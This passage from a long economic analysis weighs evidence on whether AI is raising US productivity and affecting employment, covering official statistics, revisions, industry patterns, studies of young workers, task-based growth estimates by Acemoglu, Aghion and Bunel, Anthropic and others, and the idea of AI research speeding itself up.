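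The ChatGPT Enterprise records offer mixed evidence on whether firms need to reorganise before they can use AI well. Public companies that had previously spent more per employee on management, sales and administration were more likely to adopt the product, which fits the view that a firm needs organisational skill before it can use AI well. The relationship was weaker, and could be due to chance, once Chatterji and colleagues excluded technology and other research-heavy industries. The simultaneous rise in use in early 2026 also suggests that a better product can increase use at many firms at once, without each first going through years of reorganisation.

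The historical comparison is weakest where agents can do part of the integration, because an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Agents did most of the work of rewriting Bun and the Copilot program in a new language, and a bank with forty-year-old software could benefit enormously from the same ability. Agents may need only months to make a bank's data accessible if the obstacle is an obsolete system, but they will not help if the law restricts who may see the data. There is little evidence yet on how common each kind of obstacle is, and successful rewrites at two technology companies do not provide it.

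The comparison with electricity may be too favourable to AI, because AI's errors can be harder to notice. Factory owners took decades to reorganise around electricity, even though a failed motor visibly stopped the machine. A language model can produce a wrong answer that looks right, so a firm cannot safely reorganise around it until it has a way of catching the errors.

New firms can avoid some of these obstacles, as new plants did with electricity. A company founded in 2026 has no old routines to replace, so it can design its work around agents, and it needs far less money than a factory builder did. Yotzov and colleagues find that AI use is higher at younger firms. Their survey and the survey of finance chiefs cover existing businesses, so both would miss gains at companies that do not exist yet. But new firms have to win customers from old ones, which can take years, and in banking or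 medicine they need a licence first.

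## Looking for AI in productivity and employment statistics

National statistics cover both new and existing firms, so in time they should show gains that surveys of existing firms miss. But they combine AI's effects with those of everything else in the economy, including, since 2020, a pandemic, a hiring boom and a steep rise in interest rates.

### How output per hour is calculated

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures labour productivity by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of hours worked by employees, business owners and unpaid family workers. Its headline figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, government and most non-profit organisations. Productivity growth is roughly the growth in output minus the growth in hours.

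The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that US nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate to 2.4% on 8 December, with output up 2.6% and hours up 0.2%. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Recent growth is therefore faster than in the 2010s but close to the post-war average.

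Adjusting for inflation is difficult when AI changes the product. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. If statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they miss the improvement in the software. Serdar Ozkan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, that AI's gains might also be hidden because it makes some products so abundant that they lose their value. For example, if a studio uses AI to make ten times as many animations for the same total revenue, its measured real output rises tenfold only if the price index records the 90% fall in price; otherwise it stays the same.

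### Revisions and the business cycle

The bureau publishes each quarter's growth as an annual rate, which is how much growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. This magnifies errors about fourfold. The table shows three recent revisions. The figures for the first two quarters come from Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* and Quartz (2026).

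| Quarter | First estimate, annual rate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Any of these revisions could create or erase an apparent AI effect of half a point a year. Productivity growth over a full year is steadier, but revisions to hours can change several years at once. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, without changing its estimates of output. That alone accounted for much of an upward revision in average annual productivity growth since 2019, from 2.0% to 2.2%.

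The business cycle can raise productivity without any new technology. Suppose a restaurant keeps ten waiters through a quiet year, although six could do the work, because good waiters are hard to replace. Economists call this labour hoarding. When customers return, the same ten waiters serve more meals. If some waiters leave instead and the owner does not replace them, the rest serve as many meals as all ten did. In both cases output per hour rises until the restaurant has no more waiters than it needs.

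### The case for an AI effect

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had kept growing, so fewer workers than first counted must have produced the output. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and said the United States was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase".

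The evidence in Brynjolfsson's article included a running estimate of 3.7% for GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. Official data released on 20 February showed 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. A shortfall of 2.3 points in one quarter's annual rate lowers growth over four quarters by about 0.6 points. Official productivity growth was 2.1% for 2025, or 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. The Economist also notes that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so the gap in 2025 was not unusual.

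Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had doubted that AI was showing up in the national data, changed his mind in March. According to Imas, Furman calculated that productivity was 2.2% higher than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, just before the pandemic. To reduce distortion from the business cycle, he compared growth from one economic peak to the next and found that only the dotcom era had done better since 1973. He also cited the growing number of studies of businesses. His figures are good evidence that productivity growth has picked up, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because three of the six years they cover came before ChatGPT.

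If AI is causing productivity to accelerate, the acceleration should begin after people start using AI, be greatest in the industries that use it most, and produce a gain no larger than AI's time savings could plausibly account for.

### Timing

Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that only 3.7% of US businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023. Productivity growth had already improved by then. In a November 2026 review of the evidence, Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the pickup to causes older than generative AI, mainly because of this timing. They think AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, but they expect large effects eventually.

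Productivity growth has also not risen much as more firms have adopted AI. By the Census Bureau's older measure, the share of firms using AI roughly doubled between early 2024 and September 2025. Productivity grew 2.3% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, and the latest yearly figure is 2.4%. AI may have offset a slowdown as the post-pandemic rebound ended, but the timing is not evidence that it did.

### The pattern across industries

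*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the US think tank CSIS, makes the most detailed case for a cyclical explanation. It compares the years since 2022, when productivity grew 2.4% a year, with 2013 to 2019, when it grew 1.3%. Output grew at about the same pace in both periods, and productivity grew faster after 2022 because labour grew about 1.3 points a year more slowly. In the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose from its normal 3% to about 5% a year.

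A technology that saves labour could also slow the growth in hours worked, so CSIS looked at which industries had changed. It used six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 cut hours the most, as the hoarding explanation predicts.

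The industry data end in 2024, before coding agents spread, so they are much better evidence about the start of the pickup than about 2026. Later data could also help distinguish the two explanations, because firms can shed surplus workers only once. If productivity keeps growing at 2.4% for several more years, labor hoarding will become a poor explanation.

CSIS also cites a measure of total factor productivity from the San Francisco Fed that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It rose only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose about 2.5%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that very little of that year's growth came from better technology or methods. However, one year of this series is noisy, and uncounted investment of the kind the J-curve describes would also lower the measure.

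In February 2026 the Kansas City Fed reported a less negative result. From late 2022 to mid-2025, productivity grew faster in industries where more firms used AI. But industries producing 36% of the economy's output accounted for all the growth, while gains and losses in the rest cancelled out. Retail, information, professional services and real estate contributed most, as they had before the pandemic.

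That correlation is too strong for AI to explain. In industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 points a year faster. If AI caused the whole difference and only its users benefited, productivity at those firms would have to grow about 20 points a year faster than at other firms, far more than executives report. A more likely explanation is that digital industries adopt AI early and have always had fast productivity growth. When the Kansas City Fed looked instead at how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s, AI use explained less than 3% of the variation. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information sector, which uses AI far more.

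### Size

Surveys of time saved give a rough upper limit on what AI could have added to productivity. A 2024 survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, summarised by Imas, found that users saved about 5 to 6% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. The St. Louis Fed used a similar method to estimate that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024.

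Those totals amount to 0.55 to 0.7 points a year over two years. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.1 points, according to CSIS's figures. AI could explain between half and two-thirds of that pickup, but only if people judged their time savings correctly and spent all the saved time producing more. If the true savings were half what people reported and half of that time went into extra output, AI would have added about 0.15 points a year, or around a seventh of the pickup. Both fractions are guesses, though the programmers in METR's study overestimated their gains by more than the first one assumes.

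The estimates for 2025 differ even more. The revenue and employment figures that finance chiefs gave Baslandze and colleagues imply a gain of 0.6%, while the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, put AI's contribution to TFP growth at 0.01 percentage points. By the size test, AI cannot explain the whole pickup up to 2024, but it could explain a substantial part of the pickup in 2025. Company executives mostly describe AI's gains as still to come. Lichtenberg reports that St. Louis Fed economists searched about 490,000 transcripts of calls between companies and investors and found that around 95% of the remarks linking AI to productivity were about expected gains.

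### Building AI and using it

GDP includes the construction of data centres whether or not anyone benefits from the AI they run. Carollo and colleagues report that investment in these buildings and their equipment has risen sharply, pushing up prices enough to raise overall inflation. A forecaster could easily mistake GDP growth from this spending for a gain from using AI.

Invented figures can illustrate the difference. A company builds a data centre for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported chips, and then sells $2 billion of AI services a year to law firms.

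| What happens | Effect on US GDP |
|---|---|
| The company builds the data centre | +$4 billion, because imports do not count as US output |
| The law firms buy the AI services but do no more legal work | None |
| The law firms use AI to do $3 billion more legal work in the same hours | +$3 billion |

In the second row, the AI company's output rises by $2 billion, but the law firms have $2 billion of extra costs. Statisticians subtract what a business buys from other businesses before counting its contribution to GDP, so the two changes cancel. If consumers had bought the services, the $2 billion would have added to GDP.

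Building data centres raises GDP more reliably than it raises labour productivity, because construction adds hours worked as well as output. Output per hour rises only if the builders produce more per hour than the average worker. Once a data centre is running, it can raise labour productivity by giving other workers more capital to work with.

This makes the best sign of an AI effect in the industry data harder to interpret. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, well above its average of 7.7% since 2010. The increase for the whole economy was 2.2%. But the sector includes software publishers and data centres, which sell AI as well as use it. In the case shown in the table's second row, output per worker would jump in the information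 sector and fall in the legal industry, with no gain to the country.

The sector employs only 1.8% of US workers but produces a larger share of output. If that share is about 6%, the extra 6 points of growth would add nearly 0.4 points to national productivity growth, a large contribution for so few workers. To tell how much of it comes from using AI, economists would need to separate companies that sell AI from those that mainly buy it, such as broadcasters and telephone companies. A forecaster should also look for gains among the sector's customers, since an AI boom cannot last if only the sellers become more productive.

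### The J-curve

An example shows how the J-curve could hide real gains. Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells one unit of output per worker each year. It then assigns some workers to organise its data, retrain staff and redesign jobs around AI. The firm cannot sell this work, so statisticians don't count it as output. In the last column of the table, each of these workers counts as producing one unit of investment a year.

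| Year | Workers reorganising | Output per remaining worker | Measured output | Measured growth | Growth if the reorganising counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 95 | −5.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 1.02 | 96.9 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.08 | 105.8 | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.10 | 110 | 3.9% | 2.0% |

Measured productivity dips in year 1 although nobody has become less productive. In years 3 and 4, measured productivity growth is too high because workers return from uncounted tasks to counted ones. If the United States has entered a harvest phase, the official figures now overstate growth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the true level of TFP was 15.9% higher than the official level because of uncounted investment connected with computers and software.

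The theory can fit almost any result, because weak productivity can be explained by firms investing and strong productivity by the benefits of earlier investment. Measuring the uncounted work would make it testable. As year 2 shows, a constant amount of reorganising lowers growth only once, so the J-curve can explain several weak years in a row only if firms put more into reorganising each year. Surveys of how staff spend their time could check whether they do.

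Existing figures suggest that the hidden investment is modest at most firms. The median large US firm planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, which is less than 0.2% of output if each employee produces $150,000 a year. Even if each of those dollars required ten more in uncounted staff time, the total would be about 1.9% of output. An investment of that size could hide a modest productivity gain but is far too small to hide rapid transformation.

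Evidence from individual firms could also refute the theory. Firms that reorganised around AI in 2023 and 2024 should be pulling ahead of similar firms by 2027 or 2028. If they aren't, something other than the J-curve would have to explain the longer delay. US productivity growth rose after 2022, so the national data have shown no clear dip so far. Supporters of the theory have to argue that growth would otherwise have risen even more.

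Brynjolfsson himself said that several more periods of sustained growth would be needed to confirm the trend. Growth has since been erratic, with annual rates of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and 4.9% in the third.

### Employment

Jobs data offer another way to look for AI's effects. If firms can produce the same output with fewer people, they may hire less before any gain is visible in GDP. But employment is an ambiguous measure of productivity, because a firm that becomes more efficient may also win more customers and hire more people.

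The US Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in winter 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the answers were almost the same.

Denmark has some of the best data for following individual workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of their pay and hours up to December 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect strongly, such as marketing, IT support and teaching. The study compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who did not. The average differences were close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%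 two years after ChatGPT's release.

The Danish workers did use the technology. At workplaces that provided a chatbot and training, 93% had used AI at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Fixed pay scales probably don't explain why earnings did not respond, because an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found no effect even in occupations with flexible pay. It also found none in early-career jobs.

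This is strong evidence that chatbots had not disrupted these occupations by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because employees who do more work in the same hours for the same pay would not affect either measure. Some of the saved time evidently went into other work, since 8% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. The records also end before autonomous agents became widely available.

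### Young workers in the United States

The strongest signs that AI is harming employment are among Americans aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with those in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed group fell by 16% relative to the other group, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Experienced workers had no such decline.

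The three economists updated the results in August 2026, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. By a simpler measure, the gap had grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The gap is relative, so if employment of young people in less exposed occupations rose from 100 to 105, a 19% gap would mean that employment in exposed ones fell from 100 to about 85. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment declined in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and where the work relies on knowledge that a beginner can learn from textbooks and written procedures.

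The update also gives reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks after an adjustment for education, some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. With improved data, the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring depend more on the choice of statistical method than they did before. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe the results as patterns and do not claim that AI caused them.

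Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that these jobs weakened for another reason. They used monthly unemployment-insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. In the groups exposed to AI, risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November. It then levelled off, whereas a growing AI effect should have pushed it higher. The change in risk closely tracked interest rates, which the US central bank began raising that March. Once they controlled for interest rates, whether a month came before or after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more about the risk.

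Recent graduates often cannot claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to enter AI-exposed jobs, but this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more material that language models can handle found jobs faster and earned more in their first exposed job, which is hard to reconcile with AI making their skills worthless.

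Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They also find that occupations exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, and that when they allow for changes at each firm, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024. Imas thinks both teams may be right, since models were too weak to affect many jobs in 2022 but not in 2024. The evidence on timing fits this reading. Frank and colleagues have claims data to October 2025 but LinkedIn job starts only to December 2024, so they observed little of the period in which the gap grew from 15% to 19%.

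In the summer of 2026, new graduates looked for work when many firms were using capable AI agents, which allowed a new test of AI's effect on employment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to compare their unemployment rate with that of new graduates in earlier summers. The rate did not rise significantly, either by itself or relative to the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

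This does not contradict the payroll data. A computer science graduate who takes a restaurant job does not count toward software employment, but is not unemployed either. The graduate may be much worse off without raising the national unemployment rate.

The employment gap for young workers would also have little effect on national productivity, even if AI caused all of it. If people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations would otherwise hold 3% of US jobs, a 19% shortfall would be about 0.6% of all jobs. If the people missing from these jobs found no other work and output did not fall, output per worker would be about 0.6% higher after three and a half years, or less than 0.2% a year.

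## Calculating the effect on the whole economy

Because national statistics cannot yet isolate AI's contribution, many economists estimate it from the bottom up, by adding up the savings on individual tasks. They rely on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on accounting, and AI cuts the cost of accounting by a quarter. The country can have the same accounts for 1.5% of GDP and use the other 0.5% for something else, so TFP rises by about 0.5%. In general,

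TFP gain ≈ share of the economy affected × cost saving there

Hulten's theorem is convenient because economists can use it without working out how accountants, their suppliers and their clients depend on one another. But it holds only if prices are close to costs, as they are under strong competition. Otherwise, spending is a poor guide to the resources a task uses. Production must also have constant returns, so that doubling every input doubles output. Finally, the saving must be small. If accounting became 95% cheaper, its share of spending would probably change a lot, and multiplying the saving by the old 2% share would give the wrong answer.

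### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's forecast, the lowest of the well-known ones, multiplies four numbers.

1. Tasks that AI could speed up considerably make up about 20% of US GDP.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of the economy (20% × 23%).
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, which brings the figure to 1.24%.
4. Labour accounts for only 53.5% of what the tasks cost, and AI does not reduce the rest. The TFP gain is therefore 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

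In a 2024 Fortune article, Acemoglu gave a shorter version, in which AI affects 4.6% of tasks and the gain on them is about 14%. The 14% combines steps 3 and 4.

Each number is based on very few studies. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, a field with unusually good cost data, and provides little evidence about language models. The 27% averages results from an experiment in which professional writers took 40% less time and an early version of the customer-support study, which found 14% more issues resolved per hour. These results are in different units, but converting the second to time saved would lower the average by only about one percentage point. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* then cuts the estimate to less than 0.55%, on the grounds that many of the remaining tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success for AI to learn from.

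### The same formula with higher inputs

Aghion and Bunel get a result ten times as large from the same formula. The table uses the inputs that the MIT Stone Center compares. The last two columns show the result, in percentage points a year, when each team replaces one of its numbers with the other team's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with this input raised | Aghion and Bunel's result with this input lowered |
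|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Share of that worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| All four | – | – | 0.68 | 0.07 |

Exposure matters most. The 20% figure comes from a study that assessed tasks one by one, and another study of that kind found 18.5%. The 60% figure comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. This broader definition probably includes many tasks where AI helps only a little, so combining it with a saving as high as 40% may be a mistake.

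Aghion and Bunel have a better argument about profitability. Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating is based on AI getting no cheaper for a decade. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as one estimate suggests they have, the same research on computer vision implies that the share would be about half after ten years. If they fall by 50% a year, it would be about 80%. Aghion and Bunel get a higher figure for labour cost savings by adding the experiment in which programmers built a simple web server, which Acemoglu left out because the task was too narrow. Using the highest plausible value for every input, they estimate that AI would add 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

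The formula gives a one-time gain, and the forecaster must also assume how many years it will take to arrive. If a gain of 6.8% arrived over five years instead of ten, it would add about 1.4 percentage points a year and then stop.

### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) uses records of how people use Claude instead of experiments. For each of 100,000 conversations, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need to do the work without AI and how long the user had spent doing it with Claude. For some curriculum-planning tasks, the estimates were 4.5 hours and 11 minutes. By these estimates, AI cut the time by 80% on average.

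The researchers weighted each task by the share of an occupation's time it takes up, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of US wages. They assumed no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. The total came to 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for ten years, or about 1.1 points of TFP growth a year. This assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within the decade and that models stay as they were in late 2025. Anthropic presents the figure as an exercise, not a forecast.

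To test how well Claude estimates task length, the researchers gave it descriptions of 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But the test covered only software tasks and only estimates of how long they take without AI. The time people spend on a task with AI is harder for Claude to estimate, because the chat doesn't show how long they spend checking or rewriting the result afterward.

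Adhikari (2026) points out in *The AI Productivity Gap* that Anthropic also handles large savings differently from Acemoglu. Acemoglu multiplies by the fraction of cost saved, while Anthropic uses the natural logarithm of the speed-up. The results are similar for small savings, but an 80% saving is a fivefold speed-up, so Anthropic uses the logarithm of 5, which is 1.61, about twice Acemoglu's 0.80.

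Whether the fraction or the logarithm is more accurate depends on what people do with the saved time. Suppose an accountant spends four hours a week on invoices and AI cuts this to 48 minutes. If the accountant sends the same number of invoices, 3.2 hours are free for other work, and the fraction gives roughly the right answer. Using the logarithm means assuming that the accountant still spends four hours on invoices and sends five times as many, and that customers want them.

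In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations, this time multiplying the time saved on each task by the share of attempts that succeeded. On the Claude website, Claude succeeded at about 70% of the simplest tasks and 66% of college-level ones. The estimate fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for the website and 1.0 for the service through which businesses build Claude into their own software. These figures may still be too high, because they count a failed attempt as saving no time and ignore the time the user wastes on it.

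The choice of which tasks to count affected the estimate more than the failures did. The researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, because that threshold reproduced their earlier result of 1.8 points a year. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. Fifteen conversations show that somebody has used Claude for a task, but not that everyone who does it for a living could save most of their time.

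### Estimates from surveys of workers

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, ask what AI does to national productivity, and the group's survey offers a way to estimate this from workers' own reports. The survey, which supplies the St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* data series, asks people who used AI at work last week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Everyone else counts as saving nothing. The calculation is then

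share of hours saved = share of workers using AI × share of hours each user saves

If a quarter of workers use AI and each saves 5.5% of their hours, for example, the total saving is 1.4% of all hours, the survey's figure for 2024. Economists at the St. Louis Fed later put the gain in labour productivity between ChatGPT's release and mid-2025 at up to 1.3%, or about 0.5 points a year.

The survey also casts doubt on Claude's estimate of an 80% saving. According to The Economist, 4.1% of US working hours involved generative AI in late 2024. If people saved 1.4% of all hours, each hour with AI replaced about an hour and 20 minutes of ordinary work, a speed-up of 1.34. An 80% saving is a fivefold speed-up, which would have saved four hours for each hour with AI, or about 16% of all working time. Some of the difference may come from workers who use AI for ten minutes and count the whole hour.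 The survey may also miss some large savings, because someone who saves five hours a week and someone who saves 15 would both choose the highest answer, "more than 4" hours.

These answers measure how much time AI saves, but a growth forecast requires knowing how much that saving changes from year to year. If AI saved workers the same 1.4% of their hours every year, it would add nothing to productivity growth after the first year.

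### The results compared

Two other teams have recently used versions of the same method. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimate the gains for 65 US industries separately and then combine them. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain the calculations behind the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios they wrote for Anthropic.

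| Estimate | Measure | Period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | Ten years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | Ten years | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP | Ten years | Up to 0.9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | TFP | Six years, to 2030 | 0.12 |
| Substantial | TFP | Six years, to 2030 | 0.51 |
| Extreme | TFP | Six years, to 2030 | 2.10 |
| Anthropic, ignoring failed tasks | Labour productivity | Ten years | 1.8 |
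| Anthropic, counting failed tasks | Labour productivity | Ten years | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Survey of workers | Labour productivity | Late 2022 to mid-2025 | About 0.5 |

In Anthropic's method, a given improvement raises labour productivity about 1.7 times as much as it raises TFP, because firms respond by investing in more capital. Comparing Anthropic's 1.8 for labour productivity with Acemoglu's 0.07 for TFP therefore exaggerates the difference. When both are in TFP, the difference is still about sixteenfold.

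Estimates can vary as much with the assumed speed of adoption as they do between authors. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* summarises an earlier study by Filippucci and co-authors, in which the gain in labour productivity for countries such as the United States ranged from 0.4 percentage points a year with slow adoption to 1.3 with fast adoption.

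### What the formula leaves out

Added capital can raise GDP by more than the TFP gain itself does. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP in 2030 is 3.1% higher than it would be without AI, but GDP is 8.3% higher, because the capital stock has grown by an extra 13.8%. In the extreme scenario, TFP is 13.4% higher and GDP is 32.4% higher. Treating a TFP estimate as an estimate of economic growth could therefore understate growth by a factor of more than two.

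The formula leaves out new products because it weights each task by what people spend on it today. Nobody spends money on a drug that does not exist, so its weight is zero. Work that nobody would have paid people to do by hand, such as translating Bun into another programming language, also has zero weight.

The formula also measures savings at one moment and leaves out later improvements in AI. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that such improvements matter a great deal for automation. A firm that switches to a machine as soon as it costs the same as a worker gains nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people across the industries they studied. Suppose a task costs $100 by hand and a firm automates it when AI can do it for $99. An estimate made that day would show a saving of 1%. If the cost of AI then fell by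 20% a year, the task would cost about $11 after ten years, a saving of 89%.

Faster research is the hardest omission to estimate. Aghion and Bunel leave it out and say their figure could therefore be a lower bound. Korinek and colleagues include it and find that it adds very little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. But their model assumes that new ideas do not improve AI itself, which rules out self-reinforcing growth.

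### What it may overstate

The estimates assume that people turn all the time they save into output. If half of that time produces no output, Anthropic's estimate falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the survey's from 0.5 to 0.25.

Weak links inside a job can have an equally large effect. Anthropic's main estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the tasks in each job. Anthropic finds that the estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points at an elasticity of 0.5, and to between 0.6 and 0.8 after also accounting for failed tasks. At 1.5, where workers can concentrate on the tasks that AI speeds up most, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points before accounting for failed tasks.

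None of these formulas subtracts the staff time that firms spend on reorganising. Aghion and Bunel warn that a few large technology companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs. If these companies kept new competitors out, growth could be lower than the formula implies.

### Why the calculation cannot settle the question

The formula that produces Acemoglu's 0.07 can also produce rapid transformation if the inputs are larger. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI can help with half of the economy's tasks by 2030, people use it 60% of the time they do those tasks, and it more than doubles their productivity when they use it. GDP growth then reaches 15.4% a year. These inputs are assumptions, and the economists attach no probabilities to any of their scenarios. The result is therefore not evidence that AI could help with 30% of the economy's work by 2030.

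The calculation at least shows which numbers to watch. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of tasks and that people used it for about 10% of that work, or 1.4% of all work in the economy. Under their assumptions about how much AI saves, this implies a TFP gain of about 0.3% so far. By the start of 2030, the share of work done with AI would have to grow about threefold for the modest scenario, ninefold for the substantial one and more than twentyfold for the extreme one.

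A low estimate cannot rule out rapid transformation either, because the formula is reliable only for small savings. If within ten years AI did all the labour in the tasks that Aghion and Bunel count as exposed, at no cost, the simple formula would give a TFP gain of 34%, or 3% a year, because that labour is 34% of the economy (60% × 57%). The true gain would depend on the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and everything else.

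| Method | TFP gain over ten years | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 34% | 3.0% |
| Elasticity of 0 | 52% | 4.3% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 131% | 8.7% |
| Elasticity of 1 | No limit | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the economy would grow several times faster than it has historically, even before counting any added capital, although the simple formula shows only a boom. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates are both above and below 1. Those estimates come from economies where no large group of tasks had become nearly free.

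## Judging whether AI research speeds itself up

If AI did half the economy's tasks at no cost, output would rise to a new level, but growth would then slow again unless AI kept taking over more tasks. Forecasts of lasting rapid growth therefore depend less on what AI does in offices today than on how fast it will improve. The main reason to expect very fast improvement is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI further.

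AI research could be speeding itself up considerably even if office productivity stayed flat. AI developers employ a tiny share of the workforce, so even a tenfold gain in their researchers' output would barely show up in national statistics. Large productivity gains in accounting or customer support would likewise be weak evidence that AI research is speeding itself up.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the loop into two parts. As AI systems get better at research and development (R&D), they act as a larger research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems. Other technologies have weaker loops. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, for example, yet chip makers have needed ever more research to maintain steady progress. AI already contributes something to its own improvement, and the dispute is over how much.

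### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also held about 15 interviews with staff and took no payment.

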